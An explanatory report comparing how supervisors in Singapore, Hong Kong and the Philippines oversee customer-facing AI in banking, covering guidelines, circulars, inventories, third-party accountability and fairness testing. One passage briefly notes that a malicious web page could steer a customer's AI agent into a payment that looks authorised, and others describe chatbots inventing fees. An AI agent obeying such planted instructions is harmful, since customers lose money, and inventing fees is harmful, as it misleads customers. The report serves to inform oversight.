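# How financial supervisors in Singapore, Hong Kong and the Philippines oversee customer-facing AI

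## AI systems that deal with customers, and how supervision works

Banks, insurers and investment firms in Asia increasingly let AI systems deal with their customers. Some of these systems only recite answers that staff wrote in advance. Others are AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal and can change things such as an account balance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) and the Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas (BSP), the Philippine central bank, supervise a large share of the firms that use these systems in their jurisdictions. All three license firms, and they supervise a chatbot or an agent through the firm that offers it to customers.

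### Five kinds of system

A useful way to order these systems is by autonomy, meaning how much they do before a person can step in. One banking app may well contain several of the kinds described here.

A scripted chatbot matches a customer's question to one of a fixed set of replies. A customer who types "lost card" into a banking app, for example, gets the bank's standard instructions for blocking it. The script may be out of date, or the matching may fail and send someone who is reporting a fraud to a page about card delivery. Either error delays the customer, which matters if a thief is emptying the account. But the bank can read every reply the system can give, so its staff can find and correct wrong ones.

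A generative chatbot uses generative AI, which produces new text, images or code, to write each reply afresh. If a customer asks what it costs to repay a mortgage early, it may give a clear and courteous answer that includes a fee the bank does not charge. Such errors are usually called hallucinations. In *Hong Kong Monetary Authority Issues Guidance on Gen-AI Use in Customer-Facing Applications* (2024), the law firm Gibson Dunn attributed them to insufficient training data and to wrong assumptions or biases in the model. The customer has little reason to suspect an error, since the false sentence reads as smoothly as the true ones around it. The bank cannot check every reply beforehand, and may struggle afterwards to explain why the model produced a particular one. Gibson Dunn quoted the HKMA as saying that these risks "could cause even more significant impact on customers" than simpler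 systems do.

An advice tool uses facts about a customer to recommend a product. A typical one asks about age, income and attitude to losses, then proposes a mix of investment funds. It can be technically much simpler than a generative chatbot, but its output directly informs a decision about money. A badly worded question about when the customer will need the savings could lead it to recommend a volatile fund to a retired person. The tool's designers could also make it favour the bank's own products. Either fault may take years to show, and the customer may never complain because a falling market looks like the cause.

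A bank's own agent goes further and does the work itself. The Bank of the Philippine Islands is developing one to process car loans, according to Newsbytes.PH's *On its 175th year, BPI plans wider AI rollout* (2026). Such an agent might read the applicant's documents, check income against a credit record and pass a result to the next stage. If it misreads a payslip, each later step uses the wrong figure, and the applicant sees only a refusal or a worse offer. An agent that makes payments poses a more immediate risk, because the money may be gone before anyone checks.

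A customer's own agent contacts the bank from outside. A customer might tell a personal assistant program to keep moving savings to whichever account pays the most interest. The bank then has to check whether the program represents that customer and whether the customer allowed this particular transfer. A fraudster could imitate the agent, or a malicious web page could steer it, and the resulting payment would look properly authorised. The company that built the agent may have no financial licence, in which case a financial supervisor has little direct power over it.

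Outside suppliers are a difficulty for the other four kinds too. The HKMA's *Survey on Consumer Protection*, which covered 28 banking institutions in May 2024, found that most of the generative AI applications they had adopted were off-the-shelf products from third parties. According to Gibson Dunn, the HKMA's guidance later that year made a bank's board and senior management accountable for all decisions and processes that generative AI drives, so customers who get a wrong answer and supervisors who have questions about it can both go to the bank.

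### What a supervisor does

A supervisor deals with the same firms year after year and can act before any customer has lost money, whereas a legislature writes general rules in advance and a court decides disputes brought to it. MAS's monograph *Tenets of Effective Regulation* (2010) distinguishes regulation, which means making legally enforceable rules, from supervision, which means monitoring and assessing a firm's risks, governance, controls, compliance and conduct of business.

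The relationship between a supervisor and a firm begins with a licence. *Financial services in Singapore*, an overview by the law firm CMS, describes MAS as the "gatekeeper" for institutions that want to offer financial services there. An authority can also stop accepting applications for a whole class of licence. The BSP did this for new digital banks from December 2025, according to the Daily Guardian's *PH financial system remains resilient in second half of 2025*. A firm that needs its licence to stay in business has a strong reason to listen to the authority that granted it, even where no binding rule exists.

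MAS examines firms on site and remotely, and recommends improvements. For a chatbot, examiners might ask to see test results, complaint logs and the name of the manager responsible, which a court would normally see only if a case depended on them. Supervisors generally give their findings to the firm in private. This makes it easier for a bank to admit a weakness early, but it also means that customers seldom learn which bank's chatbot had the problem.

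Supervisors also collect information across the whole sector, which a single lawsuit would not provide. The HKMA's *Fintech Adoption* (2025) builds on an assessment, completed in June 2022, of the technology that banks were using or planned to use.

Supervisors can also give instructions to individual firms or groups of firms, even when no rule has been broken. MAS can impose higher requirements on an institution if it judges that the circumstances call for them, intervene when its objectives are at risk, and sanction firms that break the rules. In September 2024 the HKMA told banks with significant operations in Hong Kong to study the feasibility of using AI to monitor for money laundering. The banks had to submit the study and an implementation plan, both approved by their boards, by the end of March 2025, and the HKMA set up a team to give them feedback. The HKMA was pressing banks to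 consider more AI in this area, although it has also issued warnings about chatbots.

MAS stated in 2010 that it does not aim for a regime so strict that no firm ever falls short, because such a regime would burden the industry and its customers and hold back innovation. A bank may ask MAS how a rule applies to a new product, but this does not mean that MAS endorses the product, and the bank remains responsible for complying with the law.

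### Which firms each authority reaches

MAS is Singapore's central bank and its only financial regulator. CMS lists banks, insurers, securities and fund management firms, financial advisers, money-changers and payment systems among the businesses MAS oversees.

The HKMA has a narrower remit. According to its *Banking Stability*, it authorizes and supervises licensed banks, restricted licence banks and deposit-taking companies. HKMA documents call these "authorized institutions" and shorten the term to "AIs", which can be confused with artificial intelligence. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission oversees securities firms, and its Insurance Authority oversees insurers.

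The BSP supervises banks and payment firms, including the companies behind electronic wallets. Philippine insurers answer to the Insurance Commission and securities firms to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

This division affects advice tools in particular. A tool that recommends a fund and an insurance policy in the same conversation falls under a single authority in Singapore, but may fall under two or three in Hong Kong or the Philippines, depending on which firm runs it and what it sells. The division also limits any comparison of the three supervisors, because another Hong Kong authority may fill a gap in the HKMA's guidance.

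### How much force each document carries

MAS has classified its instruments and set out what happens to a firm that ignores each kind. The first four rows of the table draw on this classification, as reproduced by the compliance website AML-CFT. The table includes two recent examples. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reported the guidelines that MAS issued on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all AI technologies. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) covered a handbook by a consortium of financial institutions and other industry partners, whose publication MAS announced in March 2026.

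| Document in Singapore | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act or subsidiary legislation | Has the force of law, and a breach can be a crime | Financial Advisers Act |
| Notice | Binds a whole class of firms, and MAS can make a breach a criminal offence | Notice to life insurers on investment-linked policies |
| Guidelines | Departure brings no criminal or civil penalty but can affect MAS's risk assessment of the firm | AI risk management guidelines, October 2026 |
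| Circular | Gives information and has no legal effect | Circular to banks on outsourcing cash and cheque services |
| Industry paper | Offers practical help that firms may use or leave | AI Risk Management Toolkit, March 2026 |

Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) set out what it will look for when it examines a firm. A bank that departs from them without good reason when launching a generative chatbot commits no offence. Its examiners may, however, rate it as a riskier institution, and MAS uses such ratings to decide where to direct its supervisory attention. This puts pressure on firms, though outsiders can't easily see or measure it. The new AI guidelines are not yet in effect. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, the parts on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life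 cycle start a year later.

MAS acknowledged in its 2010 monograph that institutions frequently asked for clear rules instead of flexible guidelines, because flexibility left them unsure whether they were complying and whether competitors faced the same standard. MAS replied that rules detailed enough to cover every product would stifle innovation. Both points apply to chatbots, and a precise rule about today's models could be obsolete before the next examination.

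The word "circular" means different things in the three places. A MAS circular has no legal effect. The demands in HKMA circulars vary a good deal. HKMA (2025), a circular from October, encouraged banks to review a paper of lessons from AI trials, and the HKMA's *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) shared a report, whereas the September 2024 circular on money laundering set a task and a deadline. A BSP circular can change the limits on a bank's business. Circular No. 1227 of January 2026 extended for two more years a concession that lets banks exceed their single-borrower lending limit by up to 15 percent on eligible green and sustainable projects.

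For AI the BSP chose a softer form, Memorandum No. M-2026-031. Baker McKenzie (2026) described its principles as voluntary, while Newsbytes.PH's *BSP issues voluntary AI rules for banks, financial firms* (2026) reported that they set "minimum supervisory expectations". The two descriptions are compatible if the binding force lies in other rules. A BSP official made roughly that argument in the Inquirer's *BSP drafting new rules to temper risks from AI*, while the document was still being drafted. The official said existing regulations on technology risk, cybersecurity and data privacy already covered most AI risks, leaving about 20 percent uncovered, chiefly bias, accuracy and ethical use. The percentage looks like a rough impression. Still, a generative chatbot or an advice tool is most likely to hurt a customer through bias or inaccuracy, so the official's account implies that the voluntary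 document matters most for these risks, which the binding rules cover least.

### How widely firms use these systems

Hong Kong has the best figures on how banks use AI. In the HKMA's May 2024 survey of 28 institutions that mainly served retail customers, 75% had adopted or planned to adopt big data analytics or AI. The use cases included 12 customer chatbots and 20 for automating operations and processing documents. For generative AI the share was 39%, and the uses were mostly internal. Ten were in summarising and translating, four in coding, and only two in drafting replies to customers. This suggests that Hong Kong's banks had barely begun to use generative AI with customers in 2024.

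A later survey, reported in April 2025 by the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research, found that 75% of responding financial institutions had put generative AI to use, were piloting or designing uses, or were exploring where to invest, according to Fintech News Hong Kong. Respondents expected the share to reach 87% within three to five years. The 75% is not directly comparable with the HKMA's 39% from less than a year earlier, because the HKMA asked retail-focused banks about adoption and plans, while the institute also counted institutions that were only exploring. Neither percentage shows how many customers talk to a generative system.

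The HKMA's generative AI sandbox, a limited trial of new products under its supervision, is a more concrete sign of progress. AASTOCKS's *HKMA Announces 2nd Cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox* reported that 27 use cases from 20 banks and 14 technology partners were chosen from over 60 proposals, with trials to begin in early 2026. Finastra's *Hong Kong financial institutions accelerate AI deployment and digital maturity*, which covers the company's 2026 survey, quotes its chief executive as seeing Hong Kong institutions turn pilot projects into "measurable business impact", but Finastra sells software to banks and has a commercial interest in that view.

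Large banks in the Philippines increasingly use AI for customer engagement, fraud detection, money-laundering controls and credit risk, according to the Philippine Institute for Development Studies, a state think tank. The Manila Bulletin's *Digital finance, AI can widen financial inclusion* reported the findings in April 2026. The most common use was spotting unusual patterns in transactions. Rural banks, cooperatives and savings associations were still at an early stage of going digital because of poor internet connections, scarce expertise and lack of capital. The article gives no percentages for either group. It also cites a 2021 BSP survey in which only 2% of Filipinos answered every basic question on financial literacy correctly, so many customers would struggle to notice if a chatbot misstated a loan's terms.

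The evidence for Singapore is more descriptive. According to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026), AI agents in wealth management and client engagement often review documents, generate structured assessments and produce more personalised insights for customers. Much of this sounds like preparing material for a human adviser rather than moving a client's money.

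Broader surveys suggest that firms are ahead of their supervisors in adopting AI. S&P Global reported that 30% of financial institutions said they had fully deployed generative AI, and another 43% were using it in specific teams or workflows. Only 2% of supervisory authorities described sustained deployment with continuous improvement, and S&P Global found a wider gap for AI agents. These figures are self-reported and do not single out Singapore, Hong Kong or the Philippines. If the pattern holds there, some examiners will be judging kinds of agents that their own offices have hardly used.

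## The rules in Singapore, Hong Kong and the Philippines

All three authorities have published what they expect of firms that use AI. The HKMA's main texts are two circulars on consumer protection, one issued on 5 November 2019 and the other, on generative AI, on 19 August 2024. The BSP issued Memorandum No. M-2026-031 on 24 June 2026. MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, which go into much more detail than the HKMA's circulars about how a firm should organise its use of AI.

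### The MAS Guidelines

MAS developed the Guidelines in stages. In 2018 it published its principles of Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency (FEAT), which set aims but give little detail on method. In 2024 it reviewed how banks manage model risk, the danger that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it, and published its findings in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*. It published the draft Guidelines on 13 November 2025 and gave firms until 31 January 2026 to comment. A consortium of 24 members produced the industry toolkit of March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The toolkit's handbook has 17 "considerations" for firms, and Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* lists better vetting of suppliers and better supplier contracts among them.

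In the draft, "AI" could refer to a model, a system or a use case, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. A model turns assumptions and input data into an estimate, a decision or a recommendation. A system combines one or more models with other machine-based parts, and a use case is the particular job that the model or system does. A bank's chatbot, the language model behind it and its use to answer mortgage questions would each count as AI.

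The definition in MAS's draft excludes calculators and tools whose outputs depend only on rules that a programmer wrote beforehand. A purely scripted chatbot is therefore out of scope. So is an advice tool that adds up a customer's answers and looks up a portfolio in a fixed table, even though it may influence how someone invests their retirement savings. If the bank replaces the chatbot's keyword matching with a model trained on old conversations, the chatbot comes into scope, even though its possible replies stay the same. Because scope depends on the technology, a customer who receives bad advice from a fixed table has to rely on MAS's other rules.

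The draft had four parts, which the final Guidelines keep: oversight by the board and senior management, systems for managing AI risk, controls over the AI life cycle (from choosing data to retiring the system), and the skills and infrastructure a firm needs. In the draft, MAS expected every financial institution to have at least basic policies on AI. A firm that builds AI into its business processes also had to identify its AI, list it and rate its risk, and could then match the life cycle controls to the rating. A retail bank with a generative chatbot would therefore have much more to do than a money-changer whose staff occasionally use a public chatbot to polish an email.

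### Listing and rating each use of AI

Firms first have to find the AI they use. This can be difficult because an AI feature may arrive in a routine update to software a firm bought years ago, possibly without anyone at the firm having decided to use it. In its reply to the draft, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026) asked MAS whether firms should look for AI with automated discovery tools, signed staff declarations, or a mix of both.

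The firm records what it finds in an inventory, an accurate and up-to-date list of its AI use cases, systems or models. MAS wanted the list to include key attributes of each item, and wanted firms to review those attributes regularly so that the list keeps up with newer kinds of AI. An entry for a mortgage chatbot might name the manager responsible, the supplier and version of the model, the data it can access, the questions it may answer and the date of its last test. If a supplier reports a fault in one of its models, a bank with a good inventory can quickly find every affected service without having to ask around.

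The firm then rates each item for what MAS calls risk materiality. The draft required the rating to cover at least three dimensions, which banks were already using when MAS reviewed them in 2024. Impact is the harm a failure could do to customers or the firm. Complexity is how difficult the technology is to understand and predict. Reliance is how far the firm lets the output decide matters without a person. The firm rates each item twice, once for the inherent risk before any controls and once for the residual risk after them. The firm chooses its own scoring method.

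Suppose a bank builds an agent that reads complaints about duplicate card charges and refunds the customer. A single wrong refund costs little, but the agent handles thousands. Its complexity is high because it runs on a language model, and reliance is high because nobody approves the refunds. Its inherent rating would probably be high. The bank then caps each refund at S$50, limits the daily total and has staff check a sample every day, and because of these controls it gives the agent a medium residual rating. If the bank later raises the cap to S$5,000, the residual rating is out of date even though the model has not changed. The inventory entry for an agent therefore has to record what the agent may do as well as which model it uses.

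Under the two-step rating, the firm judges its own controls, and it has a reason to judge them generously because a lower rating brings lighter duties. The draft partly addressed this weakness by asking for an independent review before the firm puts an AI system into use. No rating method can make up for a control that works on paper but fails in practice, and MAS's examiners would have to test the controls themselves to find such failures.

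For AI with a high risk rating, the draft has twelve life cycle controls by Baker McKenzie's count, including data management, testing, fairness, human oversight, security, records that let an auditor retrace the development, monitoring after launch, and management of later changes. MAS also wanted firms to have contingency plans for high-risk AI. For a generative chatbot, the plan could simply be to switch customers back to the old scripted version.

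### What changed between the draft and the final text

The clearest change is a longer transition for some sections. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS proposes comprehensive AI risk management guidelines* reported that MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition. Tan's *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026) reported that the final version keeps that period for sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems, but gives firms a second year, until October 2028, for sections 5 and 6, on life cycle controls and capability.

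The order makes sense, since a firm cannot fit controls to risks it has not yet listed and rated. But a bank that launches an agent in January 2027 could run it for 21 months before MAS expects the Guidelines' life cycle controls to be in place. MAS's existing guidelines on technology risk apply in the meantime, but MAS did not write them for systems that can misunderstand an instruction.

The second difference is that the final Guidelines put more emphasis on third-party AI. The draft listed managing third-party AI as one of twelve life cycle controls. When MAS issued the final Guidelines, it named third-party AI as one of four key expectations, Xinhua reported. The other three were oversight with clear accountabilities, risk management across the life cycle, and application in proportion to risk.

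MAS's Guidelines cover AI agents, as its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, had said they would before the final text came out, according to Fintech News Singapore. But MAS has written no separate expectations for agents, and Tan reports that it will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. Until then, firms have the general Guidelines and, for checking an agent's actions as it works, an industry white paper published with MAS in July 2026 and described in Family Wealth Report's *Compliance Corner* (2026). On 18 November, Gan also announced three national AI missions for finance, one of which is safe transactions by agents (*Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, 2026). MAS evidently regards the subject as urgent, so it is probably consulting again because it is unsure what the right expectations are.

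### The industry's objections

ASIFMA has about 150 member firms, including banks, asset managers and law firms. It supported the draft's aims and proportionate approach. Its members will have to pay to do whatever MAS asks, but its detailed complaints are still worth taking seriously because several concern real difficulties in supervising AI.

ASIFMA argued that risk comes from how a firm uses AI, how much it relies on it and what a failure would do, and that complexity is neither a reliable nor a lasting measure of it. This is partly true, since a simple scorecard that turns down loan applicants can do more harm than a very complicated model that sorts internal mail. But complexity does affect whether a bank will notice an error and be able to explain it, so a scripted chatbot and a generative one doing the same job do not carry the same risk. ASIFMA warned against making complexity a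 "primary driver" of the rating, and the draft used it as one dimension of three, so the two sides were closer than the letter suggests.

The inventory drew the most practical objections. ASIFMA wrote that a full record of every use case, model, system and supplier feature would be an immense burden and could deter firms from adopting AI at all. It wanted full entries only for higher-risk uses and a short entry for the rest. This seems a fair compromise, since a bank can hardly judge whether a tool is harmless without first recording it. ASIFMA also asked which uses count as Singaporean when a global bank runs one platform for many countries, and whether several agents running on the same underlying system need separate entries.

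The question about agents matters most for customers. A bank might run a card agent, a savings agent and a loan agent on one model. If it lists them as one item, the list is short but doesn't show that one agent can move money while another can only answer questions. If it lists every agent separately, and staff can create new ones in an afternoon, the inventory may never be up to date. Grouping agents by their permissions would be a reasonable compromise, but only if the bank controls those permissions well.

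The draft also proposed a dedicated committee, drawn from several departments, for any firm whose overall AI risk is material. ASIFMA replied that most firms already have risk or cybersecurity committees that could do the work, and that regional or global ones should qualify. It also wanted the senior officer responsible for AI risk to be allowed to work outside Singapore. Global banks develop much of their AI centrally, so the people who understand a system may well be in London or New York. But if a chatbot starts misinforming customers in Singapore, someone there needs the authority to turn it off.

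ASIFMA also thought that the draft still relied on the assumptions of traditional machine learning, even though MAS had mentioned agents, and that prescriptive rules would soon be obsolete. Yet in the same letter it asked MAS to clarify what "materially dependent" means, what a "material AI risk" is and whether any AI used in a regulated activity is automatically high-risk. It then warned MAS against definitions that would constrain firms. MAS had encountered these wishes for both clarity and flexibility in 2010, when firms asked it for clear rules in place of flexible guidelines, and AI makes both wishes more pressing.

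MAS kept the wide scope in the final Guidelines. It responded to concerns about burden by giving firms more time and applying the expectations proportionately, and told firms to work out how best to meet them given the nature and scale of their AI use. According to Tan, MAS said that respondents had expressed "strong support" for a principles-based, risk-proportionate approach. That is an accurate but incomplete description of ASIFMA's letter. Compliance may still be expensive. A note on Conventus Law described the draft as generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act but detailed enough to require major compliance work from firms in Singapore.

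### The HKMA's circulars

ASIFMA cited Hong Kong as a model of the approach it wanted, in which each application is judged by its overall risk. The HKMA's documents are shorter, and banks decide far more of the method themselves.

The HKMA sent banks two circulars in November 2019. The first, dated 1 November, sets out twelve high-level principles for AI, mostly on engineering and management, such as data quality, model validation, supplier oversight and plans for system failures. The second, dated 5 November, deals with consumer protection and covers both AI and big data analytics, meaning the analysis of very large data sets to find patterns or make predictions. It has four areas. Governance and accountability makes the board and senior management answerable for what the systems do. Fairness concerns customers who might lose out through bias, transparency and disclosure concerns what the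 bank tells customers about its use of AI, and data privacy and protection concerns compliance with Hong Kong's privacy law.

The circular of 19 August 2024 applies the same four areas to generative AI that deals with customers. Under governance, the HKMA asked banks to define clearly what each application is for, so that it does not go beyond its intended use. For example, a chatbot for questions about lost cards should not discuss which bonds to buy. The HKMA also wanted banks to validate the models properly, keep a human in the loop in the early stage of use, and consider letting customers opt out or ask for a person to review a decision.

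Neither circular has terms for agents. The instruction to define an application's scope still applies quite well to them, because an agent's actions need limits just as a chatbot's subjects do. Keeping a human in the loop works less well, because an agent that needs a person's approval for each step saves little work. A bank will therefore want to remove the person as soon as it can, and the circular gives little guidance on when that is safe.

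A circular of this kind is not a statute, and the HKMA cannot prosecute a bank for departing from it. But banks in Hong Kong must keep meeting the Banking Ordinance's conditions for authorisation, which include conducting business with integrity, prudence and competence. If a bank ignored the circulars and harmed customers, the HKMA would have grounds to doubt that the bank met those conditions. The HKMA's later circulars on AI add to the consumer circulars without replacing them.

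### The BSP's memorandum

The BSP built its memorandum around five principles with the acronym STARS. They are voluntary in that the BSP cannot punish a bank simply for not adopting them. They are also supervisory expectations, because examiners will have them in mind when checking whether a bank has met its binding duties, such as those on technology risk, outsourcing and consumer protection.

If a bank's chatbot quoted the wrong interest rate on personal loans for a month and the bank had never tested it, the BSP could act under the Financial Products and Services Consumer Protection Act of 2022 without relying on the memorandum. The Act binds banks whatever technology they use, and the lack of testing would help to show that the bank had been careless.

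This arrangement works less well when no binding rule backs a principle. According to the BSP official, this is mostly the case for bias, accuracy and ethical use. For example, a lending model that rejects applicants from certain provinces more often than their repayment records justify might break no specific rule. Compliance is then more or less voluntary, and the BSP has to rely on persuasion and on banks' wish to stay on good terms with it.

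A binding rule could close part of this gap. In 2025 the BSP published a draft circular on model risk. Rules of that type usually require banks to test their models, have people who did not build them check the results, and monitor the models in use. A circular becomes binding on banks once the Monetary Board, the BSP's governing body, approves it. Drafts and memorandums of voluntary principles are not binding.

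The table compares the main documents. All three authorities belong to EMEAP, a cooperative forum of eleven central banks and monetary authorities in East Asia and the Pacific, but it cannot impose common rules on its members.

| | MAS | HKMA | BSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Guidelines on AI Risk Management | Consumer protection circulars | Memorandum No. M-2026-031 |
| Date of issue | 7 October 2026 | 5 November 2019 and 19 August 2024 | 24 June 2026 |
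| Firms covered | All financial institutions | Banks and deposit-taking companies | Banks and other firms under the BSP |
| AI covered | All AI, including generative AI and agents | AI and big data analytics that affect consumers; generative AI that deals with customers | AI in general |
| Structure | Oversight, risk management systems, life cycle controls, capability | Governance and accountability, fairness, transparency and disclosure, data privacy | Five "STARS" principles |
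| Force | No penalty for a departure, but it can raise MAS's risk rating of the firm | No penalty in itself, but it can count against the bank's authorisation | Voluntary, with binding rules behind some of the principles |
| Start | October 2027 and October 2028 | On issue | On issue |

### Who answers for an outside model

All these texts use the word "accountability". It means that an identifiable party has to explain an outcome to the supervisor, put right the harm and bear the consequences, whoever made the technical mistake. A bank that buys its AI from another company can be accountable for a mistake without having much control, which is the practical ability to prevent it.

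Suppose a bank's mortgage chatbot sends each question to a language model on a technology company's servers. One night the company replaces the model with a newer version, while the bank's software, instructions and list of fees stay the same. The new version is better at most tasks but fills in missing details more often, and when customers ask about early repayment, it adds a charge that does not exist. By noon, several hundred people have read the false answer, and a few have decided against refinancing.

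In Singapore, financial firms will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI "developed, operated or provided by third parties", according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). In 2024 the HKMA similarly made the board and senior management accountable for everything that generative AI drives. In the Philippines, the BSP's outsourcing rules keep a bank responsible for work that it hands to others. A Philippine bank might argue that renting access to a model is not outsourcing, but this would do little to help a customer who received a wrong quote.

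Accountability after the event does not stop the false answers. The bank's tests before launch would not have caught them, because they covered the old version. Change management would help only if the bank knew about the change, which depends on its contract with the supplier. The bank could ask for advance notice, the right to stay on a fixed version for some months, or both. Monitoring needs the least cooperation from the supplier. The bank could put the same hundred questions about fees to the chatbot every hour, compare the replies with the correct figures and switch to scripted answers when they differ. The false answers would then have lasted about an hour instead of half a day.

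MAS's draft included most of these measures in the life cycle controls. If the final text keeps them there, banks in Singapore will be clearly accountable for outside models from October 2027 but won't have a full set of expected controls until a year later.

ASIFMA wanted a narrower rule that concentrated on AI a firm buys directly. It said most of its members would leave out AI that suppliers use in their own operations or in delivering a service. It argued that so many suppliers now use AI that firms could not sensibly apply the full set of expectations to all of them. This argument is persuasive for a courier company that plans its routes with AI, but much less so for a call centre that a bank hires to answer customers' emails and whose staff let an AI write the replies. ASIFMA's approach would treat the bank as having bought a service rather than AI, even though customers would be reading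 an AI's account of the bank's fees. The wording that CNA reported refers to AI that third parties operate, so it seems to cover the call centre. MAS could still exclude the courier on grounds of proportionality.

Holding a small bank accountable for a large technology company's chatbot is better for customers than the alternatives, because customers have no contract with the supplier and the supervisor usually has no authority over it. This may look unfair, since the bank has little power over the supplier and must sign its standard contract or go without. But the bank, unlike the customer, can run an open-weight model, whose files it can download and keep unchanged, on its own machines, or limit the chatbot to passages that staff have approved. Either choice may make the chatbot less fluent, but a supervisor could reasonably say that a bank unable to check a better one should accept that.

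An overnight model change is more dangerous when the AI is an agent that can make payments. If the new version interprets "pay my usual bills" a little more loosely, it may send money wrongly before an hourly test finds the fault. The bank therefore needs limits that apply whichever model is running, such as a cap on payments to new recipients, enforced by ordinary software that the supplier cannot alter.

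A bank neither buys nor runs a customer's own AI agent, so its accountability for AI in its own services seems unlikely to cover that agent. For now, much of the burden therefore falls on the customer. AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised customers not to give AI agents the login details of their financial accounts, because there are not yet enough safeguards to keep such tools within their users' instructions.

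### How early these rules are

Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) describes Singapore as one of the first jurisdictions to issue a framework for AI agents, because its Infocomm Media Development Authority released one in January 2026. That authority regulates technology and media, however, and its framework, which is for organisations in general, does not cover what MAS's examiners will look for at a bank.

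Singapore and Hong Kong were early to issue principles for AI in finance, with Singapore's FEAT principles in 2018 and the HKMA's circulars in 2019. South Korea's Financial Services Commission published guidelines on AI in finance in July 2021, and the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. American bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk in 2011, but it was for statistical models in general.

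The word is less accurate for the newer documents. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published principles on model risk in 2023, which have applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Taiwan's financial supervisor issued AI guidelines in June 2024. Indonesia's supervisor issued AI guidelines for banks in April 2025, more than a year before the BSP's memorandum.

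A comparison with the EU depends on which duties one counts. The AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, and the duties for such systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Even with that delay, the EU's legally binding duties for credit scoring would start ten months before MAS expects firms to have the life cycle controls in place.

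## Fairness principles and how they are measured

Most of the work on fairness in financial AI concerns credit scoring, where a system approves or rejects each applicant and the bank can count the results. Fairness here means, roughly, that the system does not treat some customers worse than others without a good reason. MAS, the HKMA and the BSP each define it slightly differently, and none of their definitions includes a number. Firms therefore have to decide what to measure and how large a difference is too large, and both decisions are harder for chatbots and AI agents.

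### What each authority means by fairness

Four of the 14 FEAT principles that MAS issued in 2018 for AI and data analytics ("AIDA") concern fairness. *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from the Financial Inclusion Global Initiative (FIGI), reprints all 14. Under the fairness principles, no individual or group should be "systematically disadvantaged through AIDA-driven decisions unless these decisions can be justified". A firm also has to justify using personal attributes, such as age or nationality, as inputs. It should regularly review its data and models for accuracy and relevance and "to minimize unintentional bias", and review its decisions to check that the models behave as intended.

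The word "systematically" excludes occasional mistakes. A chatbot that misquotes a fee to one customer has made an error, but if it misquotes the fee in most Tamil conversations and few English ones, it systematically disadvantages Tamil speakers. Even more depends on the word "justified", which MAS did not define. PwC's *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018) pointed out soon after the principles appeared that each firm would have to define it. Few people would object if a bank charged more to someone who had missed several repayments, but the bank would have a weaker case for charging more to residents of a district because borrowers there had defaulted more often.

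The HKMA's circulars of 2019 and 2024 focus on results. Banks should make sure their models produce "objective, consistent, ethical and fair outcomes" for customers. The 2024 circular on generative AI also warns against unfair bias or disadvantage to any group, and mentions anonymising some kinds of data as one way to avoid it. The HKMA does not give banks an explicit exception for disadvantages they can justify, although the word "unfair" probably allows for one.

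The BSP's memorandum of June 2026 has the broadest wording. The Manila Times' *BSP readies banks for wider AI use* (2026) lists the relevant principle as "Responsibility (Social Fairness)". According to a summary by the law firm DivinaLaw (2026), this means designing and using AI in a way that "avoids unfair practices or potential harm to its users", to the institution or to the wider financial system. The definition combines fairness with safety, so a chatbot that gave every customer the same wrong interest rate would breach it.

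For example, a model might give delivery riders lower credit limits because their incomes vary from month to month. In Singapore the bank would have to show that the lower limits were justified, perhaps with repayment records. In Hong Kong an examiner might ask whether a rider and an office worker with equally variable incomes got consistent results. In the Philippines the bank could point out that lending riders too much would also harm them. All three supervisors might reach the same conclusion, but the bank would need different evidence for each.

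### How Veritas made the principles testable

MAS announced Veritas, a project to turn FEAT into a working method, at the Singapore FinTech Festival in 2019. More than 25 banks, insurers and AI firms joined, and in January 2021 they published a method for assessing fairness. McCalman (2021), who worked on the method at Gradient Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, described its design in *Assessing AI fairness in finance*.

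The people responsible for an AI system answer 18 questions about it, and an independent assessor then judges how well the system fits the four fairness principles. The firm must state its own fairness objective and how it will measure it, preferably while still designing the system, because the method does not prescribe a measure. McCalman's reason for leaving this choice to firms was that reasonable people disagree about fairness. For example, some employers hide applicants' sex from recruiters while others set quotas, and both can defend their approach as fair. The assessor therefore checks whether the system meets the firm's objective, without judging whether that objective is the right one.

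The 18 questions fall into five parts, labelled A to E. *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* (Jamieson and Lai, 2021) applies them to a simulated HSBC system that chose which customers should receive marketing for unsecured loans.

In part A, the firm describes what the system is for and whom it could help or harm. HSBC's team considered that a customer who takes up a marketed loan may benefit from it or fall into debt. In part B, the firm examines its data and models for unintended bias. HSBC's past records showed a lower loan approval rate for foreign nationals, and a system trained on those records could have put them at a further disadvantage. Adjusting the threshold for foreign nationals was one way to offset this.

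In Part C, the firm measures disadvantage. The loan study started from the idea that marketing is partly responsible for a loan that the customer would not otherwise have taken. According to McCalman, the team therefore compared the default rate of customers who responded to the marketing with that of customers who walked in unprompted, overall and for groups at particular risk.

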